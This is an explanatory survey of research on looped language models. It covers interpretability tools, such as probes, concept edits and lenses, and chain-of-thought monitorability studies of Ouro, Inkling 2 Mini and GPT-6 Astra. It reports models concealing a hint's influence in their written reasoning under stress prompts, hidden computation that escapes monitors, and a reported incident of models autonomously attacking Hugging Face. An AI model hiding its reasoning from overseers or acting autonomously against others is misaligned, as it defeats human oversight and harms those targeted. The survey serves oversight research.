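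This dependence also limits what we can conclude from the noise experiments, in which loops that re-read the prompt tolerated enormous noise in their starting state. When Wang and Reid scaled the injected prompt down to a quarter of its strength, even for just the last four passes, Huginn's next token changed on all eight prompts they tested.

### Edits that later passes undo

Decoding a concept from a state doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test this, Wang and Reid replaced one concept in the state with another, such as one country with another, and checked whether the answer changed to match. In Qwen, it did in 42% of trials. In Ouro, it did in 38% of trials when they edited the state on passes two to four, but in only 21% when they edited it on the second pass alone. In the failed trials, the new answer rose in the ranking at first, then fell as later passes restored the original.

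Deleting a single concept from Ouro's second pass gave a more misleading result. All 42 answers the researchers tested stayed correct, but only six did when they removed the ten directions that best accounted for the state. Removing ten random directions left at least 87% of answers intact, so the type of information removed mattered, not just the amount.

Suppose a researcher deletes the instruction to reply in French from a looped model's activations during one pass, and the model still replies in French. That pass may still have carried the instruction, because a later pass could have rebuilt it from the prompt. Later layers in an ordinary model can also compensate for a deletion, but in a looped model the same layers run again and can repeat the deleted work. Tests on looped models should therefore delete the instruction from several passes at once, as well as from each pass separately.

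The Jacobian lens can also miss information that a model holds but is not yet using, such as a standing instruction, because it measures a state's influence on the next token. When Wang and Reid asked the models to keep lists of words in mind, the lens recovered an average of 2.4 words from Ouro, 1.8 from Huginn and 0.7 from the much larger Qwen. Another method of reading the same states recovered at least twice as many words from each model, so the lens's results reflect its own limits more than the models' memory. The ban on the company's name has little influence on the reply until a customer asks who made the phone, so the model may still hold the ban at turn 10 even if the lens shows no trace of it.

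### Decoding the end of each pass

Looping makes a model's intermediate predictions easier to read. Every pass ends at the same place in the network, so the model's own output layers can turn the state after each pass into a prediction. Olszowiec and colleagues used this to find out when each token becomes final, without training a probe or fitting a lens.

How well the output step decodes a model's intermediate states depends on the model's training. Wang and Reid applied this step directly to states throughout each model and counted how often the top token matched the one the model went on to write.

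| Where the state came from | Top token matched |
|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B, end of a pass | 64–71% |
| Ouro-2.6B, middle of a pass | 1–7% |
| Huginn, anywhere in the loop | 15–25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, layers 8 to 40 | at most 9% |

Ouro's training made the end of each pass readable but left the rest of the pass hard to read. Huginn's states are weakly readable throughout, probably because training with random numbers of passes exposed the output layers to states from many depths. The table understates what researchers can read from Huginn, because the test skipped the model's last two layers. When Lu and colleagues used those layers to decode the end of each pass, nearly all the top tokens were numbers, as expected for arithmetic. The disagreement between their two lenses therefore matters less to researchers who read only the end of each pass.

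Decoding a looped model's prediction after each pass can show when an instruction takes effect. With an instruction to reply in French, for example, it can show the pass on which the top token changes from "Hello" to "Bonjour". It shows much less about how the model follows a three-sentence limit, since the model might predict the end of the reply because it counted its sentences or because the answer was complete.

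### Whether layers keep their jobs

An attention head is one of several parallel attention components in a layer, each with its own queries, keys and values. The same head could attend to the previous word on one pass and a distant instruction on the next. Olszowiec and colleagues note that heads switch roles in some looped image models. To check for this in language models, they described each head on each pass with eight statistics about where it attends. They then divided how much a head's statistics changed between passes by the typical difference between two heads. A ratio near 0 means that heads keep their roles, and a ratio near 1 means that a head changes between passes about as much as two heads typically differ.

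The ratios ranged from 0.02 in Rec-OLMo to 0.44 in Ouro-1.4B. About half of the movement was a drift shared by all the heads, and removing it lowered Ouro-1.4B's ratio to 0.24. The remaining movement in the carry loops was nearly the same on every prompt, so it looks like a fixed adjustment for each pass. Knowledge about heads in ordinary models may therefore also apply to looped models, although the researchers measured only the last layer of each loop.

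Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, examined all the layers. Ordinary models tend to first combine information from different tokens, then build up a representation of the text, and then refine the next-token prediction. To track the first stage, the researchers measured how widely each layer spreads its attention. Their score is the entropy of the attention weights divided by the largest possible entropy. With four tokens, attention spread evenly over all of them scores 1, an even split between two scores 0.5, and attention on only one scores 0.

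In Ouro-1.4B, Huginn, Parcae and a retrofit of Llama, the scores rose and fell in a similar pattern on every pass. Each layer's attention was also more similar to its own attention on other passes than to the attention of other layers. Each Ouro pass looked much like a complete run through an ordinary Llama model. In the retrofit, the layers outside the loop handled the first and last stages, while the loop repeated the middle ones. Huginn's pattern matched no ordinary model the researchers knew of, so findings about ordinary models may transfer better to Ouro than to Huginn. The researchers attribute the mismatch to Huginn's normalization of the state at every layer.

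In all of these models except Ouro, each layer's output also converged to its own fixed point, so later passes repeated the same cycle of states. A researcher who understands one of those passes largely understands the others. Ouro's stages are consistent over the four passes it was trained with but drift beyond them. An explanation of how Ouro refuses a harmful request with four passes might therefore fail with eight, where its developers also measured refusals.

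Blayney and colleagues tested the role of stability by training small versions of Parcae that carried different amounts of the old state into the next pass. The stages drifted when the carryover factor was 1, but at 0.25 they stayed the same through 128 passes, although training had used at most 16.

A layer with a stable role can still handle different information on each pass. A head that retrieves instructions might attend to "in French" on one pass and "three sentences" on the next, and both its statistics and its spread of attention could stay the same. Similarly, in the model that followed a chain of links, the same four layers worked out a new link on almost every pass. Researchers may be able to learn a layer's job once, but they still have to check what it works on each time.

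*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests more directly whether a tool fitted to one pass works on another. It used probes to predict whether a looped model's answer would be correct before the model gave it. Probes trained on the second or third pass worked about as well on the fourth as probes trained on the fourth itself, with accuracy changing by no more than 0.02. Probes trained on the first pass lost 0.11 to 0.21 in accuracy when used on the fourth. The signal may be weaker on the first pass, which would make a probe trained on it less reliable, but other differences between passes could also explain the drop.

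### Reading preferences from loop states

A developer might want a probe that detects whether a reply follows its instructions. The nearest published work on looped models predicts which of two replies a person preferred. Kirin (2026) gave Ouro-2.6B-Thinking pairs of replies to the same request and trained probes on its internal states, in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*. A linear probe on the last pass picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. Small nonlinear networks reached about 65%. Adding the states from the other three passes did not help.

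The signal is real but weak. Length alone doesn't explain it, because choosing the longer reply was right in only 51.8% of pairs. People may also prefer a reply for its tone or accuracy, so the preferred reply isn't necessarily the one that follows instructions.

The first version of the paper reported 95.2% for a nonlinear network. Kirin withdrew that figure after finding that the test always showed the preferred reply first and that the network had learned to favor whichever reply came first. A rerun scored 94.9% with the original order and 19.2% with the order reversed. Another early result, 84.5% for a linear probe, came from testing on examples derived from the training pairs. A probe for adherence could go wrong in similar ways. For instance, if the replies that broke an instruction were all in English, the probe might learn to detect English.

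### Inkling 2 Mini and the missing trace

Most of this work concerns Ouro and Huginn, which are small models by current standards. Thinking Machines included mechanistic interpretability in its study of how easily people can monitor Inkling 2 Mini. That model uses a mixture of experts, so if the choice of experts changes between passes, the same layer applies partly different weights each time, and researchers would have to record which experts ran on each pass.

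No one appears to have traced a constraint through the passes of a looped model, from the words in the prompt that state it to the output token it changes. In the closest work, an experiment on lists of relations, Liang and colleagues found that marking a relation as already used made the model skip it. But those relations were steps in a calculation, not rules about how to write a reply.

Researchers could start by tracing an instruction with two prompts that differ only in whether they ask for French or English. They would run both and copy the hidden states at the language word from the French run into the English one, first on single passes and then on several in a row. If the first word of the reply changed from "Hello" to "Bonjour", the copied states would have carried the instruction. Repeating this at the position where the reply begins would show on which pass the instruction reached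 that position. In a re-read loop, they would also have to replace the injected encoding, or the next pass would reintroduce the request for English.

The ban on the company's name requires a different comparison, because it has no effect on most of the conversation. The researchers would collect replies to "Who made this phone?" that obeyed the ban and replies that broke it, then look for the ban in the model's states just before the name could appear. In the failed replies, if the ban was readable on early passes but not on the last, it was lost during the loop. If it was readable on every pass, the model had retrieved the rule but failed to apply it.

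## Whether looped models make written reasoning less informative

An overseer who can't interpret a model's hidden states can still read its chain of thought. If the customer-service assistant names the company, its chain of thought may mention the ban, followed by a decision to answer the customer anyway. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from the chain of thought what determined the answer. Looping could lower monitorability by letting a model do more computation in its hidden states before it writes each word.

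So far the evidence is mixed. In one family of looped models, written reasoning became less informative on three of eight tasks, but only when researchers pressed the models to hide something and ran them for more passes than in training.

### Why a loop might leave less to read

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's chain of thought can reveal misbehavior far more effectively than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The chain of thought can also help investigators after an incident. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, says in Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (2026) that the models' chains of thought were one of the only ways for investigators to work out what had happened.

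*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues that monitoring a model's chain of thought works because transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and because models struggle to keep information out of the text even when told to.

In an ordinary transformer, results move only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model can return a result to its first layer only by writing a token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text. They expect the most dangerous tasks, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, to need planning and reasoning of this kind.

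A loop weakens this argument because it returns results to earlier layers without the model writing anything. If the assistant can follow five forwarding rules within its passes, it no longer needs to write down the name it found at each step. It may still do so, because models also tend to write out reasoning they could do silently. Korbak and colleagues note that monitoring can use this tendency to catch some misbehavior, though not dependably.

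A fixed number of passes also limits how much a model can compute between one token and the next, much as a fixed number of layers does. However, some ways of saving memory can remove this limit. Huginn, for example, can cache fewer sets of keys and values than it has passes. With ten passes and room for five sets, the sixth pass overwrites what the first one stored, so the first pass on the next token can read a result from the sixth pass on the previous one. A chain of hidden steps could then grow by five passes with every token, regardless of what the model writes. Huginn's developers acknowledge that this sharing makes the computation deeper than the number of passes, but that doesn't show whether a trained model would use it for long hidden reasoning.

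Jakub Pachocki and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote the 2025 paper, now emphasize different risks. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told critics in September 2026 that monitoring might get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, replied that other companies might take hidden reasoning further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard. According to Kahn, several experts were more worried about the precedent than about any current model.

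### How to score a chain of thought

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, measured whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave a model each question with and without an extra piece of information. A second language model then read the chain of thought and judged whether the first had used that information to reach its answer.

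The score allows for the fact that a model would sometimes have been right anyway. Let *p* be the share of correct answers with the added information and *q* the share without it. At least this proportion of the correct answers must be due to the information:

R = (*p* − *q*) / *p*

If *m* is the share of correct answers in which the monitor detects its influence, then

monitorability score = *m* / R, up to a maximum of 1

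Suppose the model answers a question correctly in one of four runs without a hint and in all four with it. R is then (1 − 0.25) / 1 = 0.75, so the hint accounts for at least three of the four correct answers. If the monitor detects the hint's influence in two of the four hinted runs, the score is 0.5 / 0.75, or about 67%. If it detects the influence in three or four, the score is 100%.

Wang and colleagues used eight tasks. In five, on logic, science, engineering, health and safety, the added information was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, on general knowledge, preferences and legal judgments, it was a condition the answer should take into account. They also ran every task under two stress conditions that pressed the model to conceal the added information's influence.

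### Running Ouro for more passes

The researchers ran both Ouro Thinking models with four passes, the number used in training, and with six and eight. Under the stress conditions, monitorability fell on logic, science and engineering as the number of passes increased, and changed little on the other five tasks. The table shows the smaller model's results in one stress condition, with scores and correct answers as percentages.

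| Task | Score, 4 passes | Score, 8 passes | Correct, 4 passes | Correct, 8 passes | Tokens, 4 passes | Tokens, 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 | 54.0 | 49.0 | 10,276 | 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 | 52.4 | 59.3 | 7,082 | 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 7,693 | 8,033 |

On all three tasks, the model's reasoning was slightly longer with eight passes but revealed less about what had determined its answers, so shorter reasoning can't explain the decline in monitorability. Changes in accuracy didn't match the decline either, since accuracy rose on science and fell on the other two tasks. Across all 32 combinations of task, model and stress condition, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the change in monitorability and the change in either length or accuracy, although with so few combinations they could have missed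 a moderate one.

In a logic puzzle that the researchers chose to illustrate this change, the model had to match five students to five chapters, and the user supplied the right answer as a guess. With four passes, the model mentioned the guess 22 times in its written reasoning and treated it as the answer to aim for. With six passes, it mentioned the guess six times, as something to check against. With eight, it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess. The researchers saw similar patterns in other responses on these three tasks.

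These results don't show what happens when a model loops as its developers intended. Eight passes is twice the number Ouro was trained with, and the roles of its layers drift beyond four. Wang and colleagues left out the two-pass setting because the model's responses became too repetitive, so the comparison starts at four passes and can't show whether the first four make the reasoning less informative. The logic task also had only 50 questions, and the researchers kept only those on which the hint helped at all three settings.

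The decline in scores under stress could be a sign of better instruction following. The stress conditions told the model to conceal something, so a model that obeyed more reliably would score lower. But if extra passes had made Ouro more obedient in general, its scores on health and safety questions would probably have fallen too, and they did not fall consistently. Testing this would require giving the model harmless instructions about its written reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, and checking whether it complies at each number of passes.

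### Looped and single-pass models compared

Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six single-pass models. Two had a similar number of parameters, two had a similar number of stored layers and two had a similar effective depth. Under the same stress condition as in the table above, the looped model averaged 78.8% across the eight tasks, while the other models' averages ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Without stress, it averaged 81.4%, higher than any of the six.

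This is evidence that looped models are not always harder to monitor, but it is weak evidence about the effect of looping, because the models had different training data and post-training. Nanbeige's developer could have trained it to write unusually informative reasoning, which would hide any loss caused by its second pass. Nanbeige's two passes also add far less hidden computation than Huginn's 32.

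By contrast, Nick Kuhn and colleagues reported in September 2026 that, in one setting, deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary models with a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues cite this work as an early attempt to study looping through post-training. Depth may affect monitorability, but no one appears to have trained looped and single-pass reasoning models that are otherwise identical and compared their monitorability on a broad set of tasks.

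### What Inkling 2 Mini can do without writing

The research version of Inkling 2 Mini gives clearer evidence on the argument's second step, that looping lets a model do more before it writes. Thinking Machines measured its no-CoT time horizon, the length of task it can manage without a chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to estimate this. Researchers time people solving each question with pen, paper and a calculator, or estimate how long people would take. They then find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

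The horizon was 16 seconds with one pass and 37 seconds with three, or 2.3 times as long. So the extra passes replaced some written reasoning, though tasks that take a person half a minute are still short. Many constraints on a customer-service reply would fit within that time.

Thinking Machines also reports that the model's chain of thought grew shorter with more passes but stayed legible. Ouro's chain of thought usually stayed the same length or grew. Thinking Machines trained its research version with one to five passes, so the model had a chance to learn how much it needed to write at each number of passes, whereas Ouro was trained only with four.

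Reasoning can be easy to read but still uninformative. The reasoning "The customer wants to know who made the phone. I should answer politely" doesn't show whether the model considered the ban on naming the company. A person could also read Ouro's reasoning in the eight-pass logic example without learning that the user had supplied the answer.

The company also tested whether more passes made the model more likely to sabotage tasks it carried out as an agent, and found no upward trend in its scores. This is reassuring about the model's behavior, but the test did not measure whether an overseer could detect sabotage from the written reasoning.

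Commercial pressure may favor hidden computation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* that Thinking Machines found leaving out the loops saved 7.5% of the training cost, but the resulting model used 2.4 times as much compute to answer equally well. The research version's improvement up to ten passes suggests that a developer can also add passes after training, which is much easier than adding layers to a finished model.

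But looped models don't necessarily write less than single-pass ones. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Inkling 2 Mini wrote more than the equally capable Qwen3.8 27B. How much a model writes depends on its size and training as well as the number of passes it makes.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra made the dispute over looping and monitorability prominent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. This finding doesn't depend on whether Astra is looped, which remains unconfirmed. Kahn states as fact that it is, and reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. But Pachocki's quoted statements don't confirm the design, and he promised more details.

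OpenAI used a set of tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. Some resemble the hint experiments on Ouro, while others check whether a monitor can identify the steps a model took or predict a property of its output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score is the share of positive cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72.

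Most of Astra's lower score came from shorter reasoning that omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Astra also left its chain of thought empty or nearly empty more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but it remained in two sets of tests. In those tests, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning looked like an independent justification, much as Ouro's did with eight passes.

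A monitor given only the model's actions and final outputs did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the added information. But a monitor given everything generally did worse with Astra.

Astra can also do much more without written reasoning. OpenAI cites an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the no-CoT time horizon may have increased about tenfold. In Inkling 2 Mini's research version, going from one pass to three raised it only by a factor of 2.3. If Astra does loop and its passes have a similar effect, something else probably caused most of the increase. But a frontier model might benefit much more from each pass than a small one, so the comparison is inconclusive.

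Korbak's second reason, that models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning, also looks weaker for Astra. OpenAI told models how to write their chains of thought, such as by using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause this increase in control. The Stack, a technology news site, reported the denial as if it covered the whole fall in monitorability. Pachocki's statement that monitoring may get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture describes a broader trend, and it doesn't rule out that looping contributed to the fall in Astra's monitorability.

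The main rival explanation to looping is greater capability. Raschka disputes the claim that looping necessarily obscures a model's reasoning. He argues that stronger models need to write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese translation of his longer article. His example is GPT-5.6 Luna, which uses 80% more tokens than the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet no one concludes from this that Sol is less interpretable. Wang and colleagues also point to earlier work in which more capable models tended to be less monitorable, regardless of looping.

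Capability explains shorter reasoning well, but it is less obvious why a capable model would justify an answer on other grounds when a hint had influenced it. Both explanations can be true, because looping is one way to make a model more capable at each token, which lets it skip written steps. To separate them, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a single-pass model that performed as well as Astra both with and without written reasoning.

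### Seeing whether a model considered a constraint

For many constraints, a program can check the reply even if the model writes little or no reasoning first. Written reasoning matters more for working out why a reply broke a rule, or whether a reply that followed the rule did so for the right reason. An assistant told to answer in French might do so only because the customer wrote in French, and then answer the next customer in English.

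Suppose the assistant names the company, despite the ban, when a customer asks who made the phone. If it mentions the ban in its reasoning and then accepts the customer's claim that the company has lifted it, the developers know to work on how the model handles conflicts between the company's instructions and customers' claims. If the written reasoning never mentions the ban, the model may have failed to retrieve it, or may have considered it without writing it down and then ignored it. Asking the model afterward won't show which happened, because models can usually state a rule they have just broken.

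This ambiguity exists in single-pass models too, since checking a reply for a forbidden name takes few serial steps. Looping makes a bigger difference when constraints depend on one another. An assistant that has to reply in the language of whoever handles Anna's tickets might write out the chain "Anna, Ben, Chloe, David, Emma, Farid" before finding Farid's language. If it replies in the wrong language, readers can see which step went wrong. A looped model that follows the chain within its passes may choose the right language more often, but when it makes an error, people can inspect only its hidden states. Looping could therefore make reasoning less visible in the cases where it most improves adherence.

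The three Ouro tasks with an added condition come closest to testing this, because the model had to account for something in the prompt. More passes did not substantially change what the chain of thought revealed on these tasks. But with more passes, a monitor that saw only the model's actions and final answers found significantly less evidence of the condition's influence.

An evaluator could apply the same score to an instruction not to name a phone's maker by asking "Who made this phone?" with and without the ban. If the assistant withholds the name in 95% of replies with the ban and 5% without it, R is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95. If the monitor finds that the ban influenced 60% of the compliant replies, the score is about 63%. The evaluator could repeat the test with one to five passes in Inkling 2 Mini's research version, which is within the range the model trained on. The score covers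 only compliant replies, so the evaluator would also have to count how often the reasoning mentioned the ban in replies that named the company.
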